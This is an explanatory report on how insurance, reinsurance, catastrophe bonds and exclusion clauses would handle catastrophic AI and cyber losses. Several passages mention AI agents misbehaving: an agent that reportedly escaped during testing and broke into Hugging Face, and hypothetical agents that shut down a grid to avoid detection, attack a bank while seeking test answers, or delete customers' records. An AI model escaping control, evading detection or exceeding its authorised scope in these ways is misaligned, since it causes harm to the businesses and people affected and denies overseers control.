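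One flaw can affect most of a cyber insurer's customers, because three operating systems dominate desktop and laptop computers and three companies dominate cloud computing. The Washington think tank FDD calls this accumulation risk in its *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a comment to the US Treasury. An insurer of buildings can spread its risk across hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan, but cyber insurers and their reinsurers are much less able to diversify in this way. FDD expects AI tools that find software flaws to make the problem worse.

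### How an excess-of-loss contract works

Under excess-of-loss reinsurance, the reinsurer pays the part of an insurer's loss that exceeds a set amount. Four terms decide most of the outcome:

1. **Retention.** The insurer bears the first part of the loss from each event, say $100 million.
2. **Limit.** The reinsurer pays the next part up to a maximum, say $250 million. Anything above that returns to the insurer, unless it has bought another layer of cover.
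3. **Aggregation wording.** This specifies what must connect individual losses before the insurer can add them together and treat them as one event.
4. **Time window.** An "hours clause" restricts one event to losses that occur within a set period, often 72 or 168 hours.

For each event:

reinsurer's payment = event loss − retention (never below zero or above the limit)

Whether many losses count as one can depend on whether the contract's aggregation wording refers to an "event" or a "cause". English judges treat an "event" as something that happens at a particular time and place, while a "cause" can be a continuing state of affairs. If a model gives bad engineering advice because of an error in its training data, that error could be the single cause of 1,000 collapsed walls, although each collapse is probably a separate event. Judges also consider how closely the losses are linked by time,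 place, cause and human intention, which lawyers call the "unities". Casemine's *Unipolsai Assicurazioni Spa v Covéa Insurance Plc*, a summary of a 2024 appeal, describes the unities as an aid to judgment, not a definition.

The wording also sets how strong the connection must be. One common phrase requires losses "arising out of and directly occasioned by" the same thing. The restaurant policy described in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal say no change in approach to aggregation* was looser, covering losses "in connection with a single occurrence".

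### The same 1,000 claims, counted differently

Suppose many companies use the same AI agent to maintain their databases, and the agent starts deleting records after a faulty update. One insurer receives 1,000 valid claims of $400,000 each, a total of $400 million. The insurer has the reinsurance described above, with the full limit available again for each new event.

| How the contract counts the claims | Loss per event | Reinsurer pays | Insurer pays |
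|---|---|---|---|
| One event | $400 million | $250 million | $150 million |
| Two equal events | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Four equal events | $100 million | Nothing | $400 million |
| 1,000 events | $400,000 | Nothing | $400 million |

The insurer would argue that one update caused all the losses. The reinsurer could answer that the agent made different mistakes at 1,000 companies, on different days and under different instructions. The insurer probably has the better argument if a single update was faulty. Its argument would be weaker if nobody had changed anything and the model simply tended to delete things.

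Insurers sometimes want a loss to count as more than one event. If each claim were $2 million, the total would be $2 billion, and the reinsurer would pay $250 million for one event but $500 million for two. For a similar reason, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center argued that the two aircraft strikes were two occurrences, since its insurance paid up to about $3.5 billion for each. In 2004, one jury found a single occurrence for most of the insurers before it, because of how their policies defined the term, and another jury found two occurrences for a different group of insurers.

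The time window can also reduce how much the reinsurer owes. Suppose the agent deletes 50 companies' records a day for 20 days, and the insurer loses $20 million a day. With a 168-hour window, the insurer could typically divide the losses into two periods of seven days and one of six, with losses of $140 million, $140 million and $120 million. After subtracting the retention from each, the reinsurer would owe $40 million, $40 million and $20 million, a total of $100 million instead of $250 million.

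Under a quota share, the reinsurer pays a fixed percentage of every claim, so a 40% share would be $160 million however the events were counted. Quota shares still dominate cyber reinsurance, according to S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, but reinsurers are increasingly using contracts whose payouts depend on events or total losses.

### Was Covid-19 a catastrophe?

These disputes are rarely resolved in public. They normally go to confidential arbitration, as CMS's *High Court rules in favour of reinsureds* explains, so a ruling becomes public only if someone appeals. HFW's *Reinsurance catastrophes and hours clauses* calls the 2024 Covéa case the first in which English courts considered what "catastrophe" means.

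Covéa had insured children's nurseries that had to close on March 20, 2020 because of the pandemic. Its claim involved losses of about £69.3 million. Its reinsurance contract covered losses above £10 million from "one catastrophe" and had a general time window of 168 hours (4 Pump Court, *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance*, 2024).

The reinsurers said that a catastrophe had to be sudden and violent and cause property damage, whereas the pandemic was an ongoing state of affairs. They also said that a closed nursery loses income day by day, so only income lost in the first 168 hours counted. If Covéa's losses had been spread evenly over about 15 weeks, they would have been roughly £4.6 million a week. That is less than the retention, so the reinsurers would have owed nothing on this argument.

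The Court of Appeal ruled against them on both points. It held that the outbreak could be a catastrophe and that the arbitrators were entitled to find that it was. It also held that each nursery's loss occurred when the nursery closed, so the later weeks of lost income counted too. In the database example, the same reasoning would help an insurer whose customers all lost their records on the first day and then took three weeks to recover. It would not help much if the deletions were spread over three weeks.

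The ruling is a limited guide to AI losses. The arbitrators had found that Covid-19 was a coherent, discrete happening with a sudden onset in Britain in early March 2020. Harm from a model that gave slightly worse medical advice every month for two years would be much harder to describe that way. The judges were also interpreting one property contract, and a cyber contract might define "event" differently.

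### An index firm declares property catastrophes

Some contracts avoid this argument by using a loss figure for the whole industry. In the United States, this figure usually comes from Property Claim Services (PCS), part of the data company Verisk. PCS declares a catastrophe when it expects an event to cost insurers more than $25 million. According to Artemis' *How PCS integrates Contributor, Verisk, and Public Data to define industry losses*, the event must also be likely to affect most of the insurance market and lead to a significant number of claims.

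The railway station attack might not qualify. Its $450 million of property damage is 18 times the threshold, but nearly all of it falls on one railway and perhaps one insurer. A hailstorm that dents 10,000 cars at $3,000 each would cost $30 million and could easily qualify, even if nobody was hurt. (PCS also tracks terrorism separately, with a $25 million threshold and a definition that requires an ideological, religious or political aim.)

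PCS was already using the $25 million threshold in 2005 (Claims Journal, 2005), so inflation has since made it easier to reach.

A PCS estimate involves quite a lot of judgment. Verisk's *Everything You Need to Know about PCS* describes a hypothetical storm in which insurers with 80% of the market for personal property report $1 billion of losses, and PCS scales this up to $1.25 billion. For commercial property, insurers with 58% of the market report $1.3 billion. Scaling this up in the same way would give $2.24 billion, but PCS estimates $1.6 billion because a few very large losses can distort commercial figures. A reinsurance contract that paid when industry losses passed $4 billion would pay with the higher commercial figure but not with the lower one.

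Estimates can also take a long time to settle. PCS took about four months for Hurricane Irene and about 24 months for Hurricane Katrina. The issuer of Mariah Re, a $100 million tornado bond whose investors lost their money, challenged the use of PCS data in court, but a federal judge in New York dismissed the case in 2014. The parties had agreed in advance to rely on that data, which made it hard to object later.

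### A minister certifies terrorism

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required commercial insurers to offer that coverage again and committed the federal government to paying part of very large losses. The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the event as an act of terrorism after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, and courts cannot review that decision.

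An attack must cause more than $5 million of insured losses to qualify for certification. The government pays only if insured losses from certified acts exceed $200 million in a year across the industry, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums from the previous year in the relevant lines of business. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible. Total payments by the government and insurers stop at $100 billion a year.

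Suppose the station's insurer earned $500 million in those premiums, so its deductible is $100 million. It pays the railway its $300 million policy limit, and the Secretary certifies the attack. The government covers 80% of the $200 million above the deductible, or $160 million, leaving the insurer with $140 million. If the insured loss had been only $190 million, and no other certified attack had happened that year, the government would have paid nothing and the insurer would have borne all $190 million. The insurer is $50 million better off with the larger loss. (All this assumes that the policy covered chemical attacks in the first place.)

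The Treasury has never certified an act of terrorism. It did not certify the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, so businesses were unsure which of their policies would cover their losses. FDD thinks certification suits rare attacks better than cyber losses, most of which are unrelated to terrorism.

The U.S. federal terrorism insurance programme expires on December 31, 2027, according to a notice from the U.S. Treasury. The House voted in June to extend it for seven years (InsureReinsure, 2026, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*). Its bill would also tighten the deadlines for certification (Recamara, 2026, *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization*). The Senate passed its own bill on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two bills differ on key thresholds (Rosanes,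 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

### A regulator counts nuclear casualties

American nuclear law comes closest to counting harm as the state AI laws do. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether an accident is an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Its rules require a substantial release of radiation beyond the site, and also substantial damage there, which means at least one of these:

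- Five or more people die or need hospital treatment within 30 days, with clinical signs of injury from the nuclear material.
- One person suffers at least $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together suffers at least $5 million.
- At least 50 people each suffer $5,000 or more of damage, and the total is at least $1 million.

The third test is unusual because it combines the number of victims with a minimum loss for each. It could cover small losses to everyone in a small town while excluding thousands of trivial complaints.

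The finding removes most of the defendants' legal defences, though it does not determine whether insurance pays. Victims no longer have to prove that anyone was at fault, only that the accident caused their injury and how much it cost them. This is a strong reason to keep the thresholds low.

The Commission has judged one major accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. It decided in 1980 that this was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, because too little radiation had escaped. Tens of thousands of people had left their homes and insurers had paid many of their expenses, but economic damage was not enough without a substantial release of radiation. People who claimed that radiation had injured them therefore had to prove fault as well. They could not appeal the finding, because the law makes the Commission's decision final.

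### What makes a cyber catastrophe bond pay

Catastrophe bonds differ in what has to happen before investors lose their money. Most of the early cyber deals that the Geneva Association (2026) lists have an indemnity trigger, so the payout depends on the sponsoring insurer's own losses.

The insurer Beazley sponsored a $300 million bond of this kind in December 2025. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* describes three classes of notes:

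| Class | Size | Starts to lose money when one occurrence costs Beazley | All lost at | Initial modelled chance of any loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $140 million | $1 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.98% |
| B | $100 million | $600 million | $1 billion | 1.81% |
| C | $60 million | $500 million | $600 million | 2.33% |

If one attack cost Beazley $700 million, Class C investors would lose everything. Class B investors would lose about $25 million, because the loss would use up a quarter of their layer. If two separate attacks cost $350 million each, no investor would lose anything. With an indemnity trigger, the parties can therefore still dispute what counts as one occurrence.

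A bond with an industry-loss trigger pays out based on insurers' combined losses rather than the sponsor's own. According to Artemis, Swiss Re marketed a bond that would start paying when one event cost US cyber insurers $9 billion and pay in full at $11.5 billion, using loss figures reported by a company called PERILS. Domestic US insurers' cyber claims for all of 2023 were about $3 billion, according to FDD. When a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, analysts estimated worldwide insured losses at up to about $1.5 billion.

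PERILS also has data on only part of the market. At its launch, the index used data from insurers with 40% to 50% of US cyber business and covered only events above $500 million (Insurance Insider's *Perils and CyberAcuView launch US cyber industry loss index*). PCS has a lower threshold of $250 million for a global cyber catastrophe. Its definition covers accidents as well as attacks. They must share a common source, cause, scenario or mechanism and affect more than one insurer and more than one policyholder, which PCS decides in its "sole judgment".

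The simplest trigger is a physical measurement. Hannover Re's Cumulus Re bonds pay if named cloud services fail in certain US regions for longer than a set time, which was 24 hours in the first two issues. Those issues would have paid nothing for a 23-hour outage, even if it ruined hundreds of businesses. Artemis' *Hannover Re renews Cumulus Re parametric cloud outage cat bond at $35m* reports that the waiting time changed somewhat in the 2026 issue. The analytics company Parametrix monitors the outages and makes the calculation.

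This leaves little to dispute, but the payment may not match the sponsor's loss. An indemnity trigger ties the payment to that loss, which gives the parties more to dispute. No court seems to have publicly ruled on any of these cyber triggers yet.

### Lloyd's and the "impacted state"

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace where groups of investors, called syndicates, insure large and unusual risks. In August 2022, Lloyd's told its syndicates to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Insurers Must Exclude Catastrophic State-Backed Cyber-Attacks* (2022) quotes Lloyd's concern about "systemic risks that syndicates could struggle to manage", where "systemic" has its insurance meaning.

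Older war exclusions had just failed in court. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after the NotPetya malware, which Western governments blamed on Russia, spread through its computers. Its insurers cited an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. New Jersey courts ruled for Merck in 2022 and again on appeal in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled before the state's highest court decided the case.

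Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* explains that Lloyd's now requires an exclusion for state-backed cyber-attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security. Lloyd's also requires a robust basis for deciding which state was responsible. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that run Lloyd's syndicates, publishes model clauses, and its *Published LMA Model Cyber Clauses* still included one of them, LMA 5567A, in March 2026.

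The LMA 5567A clause in Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025) excludes losses from war, from cyber operations that are part of a war, and from any cyber operation that makes a country an "impacted state". A country is an impacted state if the operation has had a "major detrimental impact" on its security or defence, or on its functioning because of disruption to an essential service such as finance, health or utilities.

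Suppose a foreign military uses malware to disable a country's payment system for two weeks. A shop in that country probably has no cover for its losses. If the malware spreads to the computers of a shop abroad, that shop is covered, because the third exclusion doesn't apply to systems outside the impacted state. But the exclusion does apply if the shop abroad loses sales because it relies on a server inside the impacted state.

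A two-week failure would clearly qualify, but the clause does not define "major detrimental impact" by hours, people or money, so it is unclear whether a six-hour failure would too. Lockton's broker guide *Cyber insurance* notes that the list of essential services is also incomplete, and that whether an attack on transport or telecommunications qualifies would depend on the insurer's analysis.

The insurer must prove that the exclusion applies. Both sides consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" they have about who was responsible, which may include a government's official attribution. If they still disagree, a court or arbitrator decides. The first model clauses, from 2021, made attribution by the affected country's government the primary factor, according to Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber attack insurance exclusions*. The current text gives governments less power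 over private contracts but also makes the outcome harder to predict.

Other wordings use tests besides the amount of damage. One that Chubb submitted to Lloyd's depends partly on how states react to an attack, for example by declaring war, ordering the use of force or acting through NATO (Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents*). A policyholder can more easily check whether NATO has acted than whether an impact was "major". But the policy could treat two identical attacks differently because one government chose not to retaliate.

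The Lloyd's Market Association classifies cyber war clauses for compliance with Lloyd's rules but warns in *Cyber War Clauses* that it gives no advice on whether any of them will work. Insurers have rarely invoked war exclusions in cyber policies, according to Lockton's *Cyber insurance war exclusions, explained*, and FDD says there is no settled case law on what counts as cyber war.

| Line | Main test | Who makes the finding |
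|---|---|---|
| Excess-of-loss reinsurance | Losses from one event or catastrophe exceed the retention | The parties, then arbitrators or a court |
| US property catastrophe | Over $25 million, many claims, most of the market affected | PCS |
| US terrorism programme | Over $5 million to certify, over $200 million for payment | Treasury Secretary |
| Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | Substantial release, plus casualties or damage | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
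| Swiss Re cyber bond | $9 billion US industry loss from one event | PERILS |
| Cumulus Re cloud bond | Outage longer than the waiting time | Parametrix |
| LMA 5567A | State-backed operation with major detrimental impact on a state | The parties, then arbitrators or a court |

### When no state directed the attack

Under the LMA 5567A exclusion, an attack counts as a cyber operation only if a state carries it out, directs it or controls it. Suppose a private company's AI agent escapes during a test, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face, and shuts down a country's payment system for two weeks. The damage is the same as if a military had done it, but the exclusion doesn't apply because no state was involved. Insurers would owe every policyholder with a valid claim.

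This result is odd because Lloyd's wanted the exclusion out of concern about too many claims at once, and an agent acting alone could cause as many as an army could. The clause is dated January 2023, when it was reasonable to assume that only a state could do so much damage.

The clause is harder to apply when a state starts an operation and the agent goes further than anyone intended. An intelligence agency might tell an agent to copy files from an electricity company, and the agent might shut down the grid to avoid detection. The policyholder would argue that the state had lost control of the agent. The insurer probably has the better case, because the clause already counts copying information as a cyber operation and requires only use "by" a state, not proof of control. But a judge might hesitate to call a blackout state-backed if the state had tried to prevent one.

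Evidence may be the biggest problem. Investigators often identify state hackers by their reused tools, working hours and choice of targets. But an agent can write new tools for each attack and work at any hour, and a ministry and a criminal gang could run the same model. In the Hugging Face case, the answer came from OpenAI's own investigation, but a hostile government wouldn't volunteer its logs. The insurer has the burden of proof, so it would normally have to pay if nobody could establish who instructed the agent.

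The terrorism programme has a similar gap. The Secretary can certify an act only if one or more individuals committed it in an effort to coerce the public or influence the government. An AI agent that attacks a bank while looking for the answers to a test has no such aim, and perhaps no individual committed the act. The Secretary probably could not certify it, even if it caused losses of tens of billions of dollars.

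Some clauses depend on the type of failure or how widely it spreads, so insurers don't have to establish who was responsible. Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) lists infrastructure exclusions, which apply when infrastructure outside the policyholder's control fails, and "widespread event" clauses, which can either exclude such events or cover them on set terms. Insurers can also exclude AI by name. Infrastructure exclusions can leave customers without cover they wanted, because companies buy cyber insurance partly out of fear that a supplier they can't control will fail.

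FDD proposes a federal cyber reinsurance programme for the largest losses, which would pay once losses across the industry passed a set total. Nobody would have to certify an attack or identify a motive, and the government would later recover its money through surcharges on policies. The programme would still exclude war and other risks that insurers consider impossible to model, so an attack by an agent of unknown origin could again raise the question of attribution.

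## Are catastrophic AI losses excluded, capped or covered?

Most American businesses buy commercial general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone, damage someone's property or cause certain other harms, such as defamation. The standard policy did not mention AI until 2026, when ISO, a Verisk subsidiary that writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions.

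### Exclusions without a minimum loss

CG 40 47 is the broadest of the three, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025), which reproduces their wording. It excludes bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes defamation) arising from generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from separate policies on a company's products and completed work.

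None of the forms sets a minimum loss. If a restaurant's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a dish contains no nuts, and the customer needs $20,000 of hospital treatment, an insurer using CG 40 47 can refuse the claim, just as it could refuse a $2 billion one. But it would have to pay, up to the policy's limit, for a gas explosion that killed 30 people if AI had nothing to do with it. This makes sense for the insurer, because the limit already caps what it pays for one policyholder but not how many policyholders claim at once after a widely used model fails.

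The causal test also looks loose. The insurance broker Gallagher's alert *What construction companies should know* warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. If people hurt in the railway station attack sued the railway over its poor ventilation, the railway's insurer could argue that the injuries arose out of generative AI. The railway used no AI, but the attackers did, and the form doesn't specify whose AI counts. A judge might well find the link too remote, since American courts tend to read exclusions narrowly. The exclusion wouldn't affect the railway's cover for its own trains, because these forms change only liability policies.

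W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, leaves less room for that defence. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces its "absolute" exclusion, intended for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and people who manage employee benefit plans. The clause excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", whether by the policyholder or a stranger. If shareholders sued the railway's directors for ignoring warnings of an attack, the exclusion could remove the directors' cover if the attackers had used an AI model, but not if they had used only a textbook.

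The word "alleged" is the most contentious part. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, objects that a plaintiff's lawyer could strip a defendant of cover just by mentioning AI in a complaint. Insurers have a reason for the word, because they often have to start paying defence lawyers before anyone knows whether an allegation is true. But the wording is harsh on a company that never used AI.

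### What counts as AI

ISO's forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system or model "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". Verisk based this definition on definitions from government sources and the NAIC, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

Take the chemical plant where a model misreads a sensor, opens the wrong valve and harms 66 people. If engineers wrote the controller's rules by hand, it was not trained on data, and ISO's exclusion doesn't apply. If it was a trained model, the answer depends on whether an instruction to a valve is a "response". The insurer would say that it is. The plant would point out that the form is about *generative* AI and that its examples are things like text, images and code. Berkley's definition would settle the matter for the insurer, since it covers systems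 that infer how to generate "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". (Berkley's clause is for other kinds of policy, but an insurer could put the same definition in a liability policy.)

ISO's definition also depends on what a system can do. A language model that steers a warehouse robot counts as generative AI because it can generate text, even if the accident it caused was dropping a crate on someone. As general-purpose models replace narrower software, the exclusion will apply to more accidents even if insurers leave its wording unchanged.

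Berkley's definition closely follows the EU AI Act's but drops the reference to autonomy. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to London insurers, sets out the EU definition beside several others and gives Berkley's text as an example. The Act's definition can be broad because most of the Act's duties depend on further tests, such as whether a model poses systemic risk in the EU sense. The exclusion has no further test, so ordinary forecasting software could be enough to defeat a claim. The National Law Review article also questions whether the brokers, claims handlers and judges who have to apply the definition will understand it.

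### What insurers have adopted, and what remains silent

CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, and counts more than 60 insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026. These figures don't measure how many insurers apply the exclusions. AIG, for example, filed for one but said it had no current plans to use it. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that in July the Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them. It also quotes a lawyer who said there was still no leading court case on what the exclusions mean. By then, Verisk was considering further exclusions for AI agents.

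A policy that neither includes nor excludes AI provides what insurers call silent cover. CSIS cites an estimate from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. AIUC sells AI insurance, so it benefits when companies worry about gaps in their older policies, but a high figure is plausible because the market for ordinary business insurance is far bigger than the market for AI insurance.

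Silent cover may turn out not to apply when someone makes a claim. Suppose a hospital's own AI agent deletes its patient records. The hospital's cyber policy might cover damage by an unauthorised user, but the hospital had authorised the agent. CSIS reports that security chiefs who reviewed the Hugging Face hack advised their peers to check how their policies define "user", because a definition limited to employees and contractors might leave out a rogue agent. The hospital could claim against the developer instead, but Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* predicts that developers will argue that the customer set the agent up badly.

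For now, general liability policies without the new forms may still cover deaths, injuries and physical damage caused by AI, which are also the main harms in California's definition of catastrophic risk. CG 40 47 excludes these harms, so each insurer that adopts it reduces the insurance money available for the disasters the state laws describe.

### Limits beside the billion-dollar line

A small specialist market does cover AI by name. CSIS gives these limits:

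| Cover | Highest limit | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla, for AI errors and underperformance | $25 million | 2.5% |
| AIUC, for AI agents | $50 million | 5% |
| OpenAI's own cover for emerging AI risks, as reported in 2025 | $300 million | 30% |

A disaster that just reached California's property threshold would cost more than three times OpenAI's reported cover of $300 million. Deaths could use up the cover faster. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum cite a $243 million award against Tesla in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, over a single fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system. Two awards of that size would exceed OpenAI's cover, and California's threshold is more than 50 victims. OpenAI's own definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, and its cover would pay only 0.15% of a $200 billion loss.

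Some of the newest policies have broad triggers. Cowbell's policy for small and medium-sized US businesses, launched in November, covers an "AI Incident", which includes an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope, acting without required approval or failing to operate within established controls (Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). No one has to be hurt, so in this respect the policy is broader than California's reporting rule on loss of control. However, it was designed for errors such as a bookkeeping agent paying the wrong supplier, not for a chemical attack.

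Older cyber policies often cap AI losses with a sublimit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss within the policy's overall limit. CSIS describes AI sublimits as a small fraction of that overall limit. If a company has a $10 million cyber policy with a $500,000 sublimit for AI, and an AI agent causes a $4 million loss, the insurer pays $500,000. Other policies restrict who can claim. AXA XL's 2024 addition to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT.

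Those users can't expect to recover much from the developer either. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a firm that pays $60,000 a year and loses $5 million could recover at most $60,000. OpenAI and its main rivals do protect customers against intellectual property claims. The cap applies only to customers, so the victims at the station could still sue OpenAI for their full losses if it had built the model.

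### What the studies measured

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* gives the most detailed account of which AI threats insurers cover. Three coders compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public material such as product pages and regulatory filings. They found some public position for 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in 52.7% of those 461, were silent in 27.5% and excluded it in 19.7%.

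The first figure is an upper bound, as the paper acknowledges, because the coders counted a product as covering "hallucination" if its marketing named it. The balance also depends on how they coded the ISO forms. They counted only three threats as excluded by those forms, compared with 39 for Berkley's clause, although they expected the ISO forms to exclude more in practice. If they had counted 39 for the ISO forms too, and the extra 36 had previously been coded as showing no position, the share covered would have fallen to 48.9%. Readers can also learn very little about cover for catastrophes from these percentages, because a product with a $25 million limit counts the same as one with a $25 billion limit.

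The paper found no public product that covers losses across many insurers' customers when one foundation model fails. A related study matched the same threats with 3,054 real incidents and found little relation between what products cover and what goes wrong. Seven products were described as covering model drift (a gradual decline in accuracy), which had caused none of the recorded incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

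The Lloyd’s Market Association asked its members for their opinions in 2025, because there were so few claims to study. It received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters, and had enough to report on four of its 65 scenarios. It scored each out of five for how plausible it was and how large a loss it might cause, then multiplied the two:

| Scenario | Plausibility | Size of loss | Product |
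|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's clients bad advice | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| AI malfunction causes system downtime | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| Self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| AI-designed or AI-made products need a recall | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

The highest possible score is 25, so the underwriters were only moderately worried. But no scenario drew more than 19 responses, so the 58% who thought bad advice could cost a full policy limit were probably 11 people out of 19. The survey also measured the size of a loss as a share of one policy's limit. An error that used up the limits of 10,000 policies would score five, the same as an error that used up one. Even with thousands of respondents, the survey couldn't have shown the kind of catastrophe insurers fear most.

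Laux and colleagues work for CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers. They sort AI losses into six families:

1. Legal exposure from a model's design, such as copyright claims over training data.
2. Bad information that a person then acts on.
3. Bad decisions that the AI carries out itself.
4. Physical harm, whether accidental or intended.
5. AI as a tool for fraud and cyberattacks.
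6. Failure or withdrawal of a model, or of something it depends on.

They consider the sixth among the most systemic, in the insurers' sense. Their example is Anthropic's Fable 5, which went offline in June 2026 under US government pressure, three days after its release, and returned on July 1. A company that had built its customer service on the model in those three days would have lost access at the same time as every other user, even though the model had not malfunctioned.

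The framework is so far a checklist, without probabilities or loss estimates. The grid that matches the six families with types of insurance is blank for each insurer to fill in. Even a complete grid would not show how much an insurer could lose. As Laux and colleagues explain, an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for, and an outage matters much more to a hospital that uses Claude for triage than to one that uses it for newsletters.

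None of these studies estimates the cost of an AI catastrophe. An essay in AI Frontiers, an online publication, suggests a fairly cheap way to start estimating it. The Treasury's terrorism programme already asks insurers what they would lose in a hypothetical attack, such as a bomb in a shipping container at a major port, and could ask the same about AI. The answers would be guesses about events nobody has seen, but insurers would at least have to check their policies to produce them.

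### When a company can't pay

The largest disasters could cost more than any developer owns. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, calls this the judgment-proof problem, because a court can't collect money that a company doesn't have. It leaves victims without compensation, and it also weakens the company's financial reason to prevent the disaster:

company's expected payment = probability × harm or assets, whichever is smaller

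Suppose a company has assets of $20 billion. Each year, its models have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $2 billion accident and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $20 million a year from the accident and $1 billion a year from the catastrophe, 50 times as much. But the company can lose only its $20 billion, so its expected payment is $20 million a year for each.

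Suppose a safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve the chance of the catastrophe. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the company only $10 million, so fear of lawsuits alone wouldn't make the company buy it. Executives have other reasons to avoid killing people, and shareholders don't want to lose everything. But Friedman argues that competition discourages spending on safety, because a company that diverts money and computing power to it can fall behind a rival.

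Ordinary insurance doesn't cover harm that exceeds a company's assets. A $300 million policy pays for the first $300 million of harm, which the company could have paid for itself. Insurance against the harm beyond its assets would mostly protect people outside the company, so the company has little reason to buy it. This is the strongest argument for making insurance compulsory, as Trout proposes.

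Compulsory insurance would also need a very high coverage limit. In the example, if the premium equalled the expected loss, the policy would have to cover $200 billion before the safeguard saved $100 million a year in premiums. According to CSIS, the most coverage that frontier developers can visibly buy is in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Some have reportedly considered captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that a company owns and funds itself. A captive that keeps the risk, which CSIS calls "a balance sheet partition", adds no outside money.

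The insurer must also notice the safeguard and charge less for it. Schwarcz and Wolff, whose research CSIS discusses, found that cyber insurers largely failed to do this and competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. AIUC is trying to do better by requiring certification, with quarterly tests by outsiders. That should help with ordinary errors, but passing these tests is weak evidence about the risk of a one in 1,000 catastrophe.

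*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* also proposes wider use of punitive damages, which exceed the harm done, to address uninsurable catastrophic risks. This could work if a small accident exposed a much larger risk, because a court could charge the company for that risk while the company could still pay. But the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, which nobody does well.

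### Proposals for the largest losses

| Proposal | What would trigger payment | Money suggested |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe bonds | A court award, a measurable event, or industry-wide AI losses above a set level | $350 million to $500 million at first |
| A developers' mutual | Not specified | Not specified |
| A layered federal backstop | A certified failure of a foundation model, with total losses above a threshold | About $500 million privately, then tens of billions from industry, then federal money |
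| Shared residual liability | A developer runs out of money, or damages pass another set level | Whatever the developer can't pay |

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds themselves and pay investors a yearly return. The essay assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a return of 10% to 14%, because investors want a higher return for a risk they can't model. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is at most half of California's $1 billion property threshold, though the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, according to the essay.

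A court award is easy to verify, but victims might wait years for it. A measurable event would be faster, and the essay's example is an AI gaining access to resources above some level without human direction. The Hugging Face hack might have met that description. But while an outside firm can detect a cloud failure itself, most of the evidence about an escaped agent is in the developer's own logs. The bond would also pay that developer's liabilities, so investors would need an independent monitor inside the company. If payment depended on total losses across the industry, someone would have to decide which losses AI caused, and ordinary claims records often won't show that. The essay suggests a compromise in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it. This prevents false payments, but victims would again have to wait for a court.

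The plan would use an index of developers' safety practices to charge safer developers less, but at these prices the incentive is weak. Even if the riskiest developer paid $20 million a year and the safest paid $10 million, the difference would cover only a tenth of the cost of the safeguard in the earlier example.

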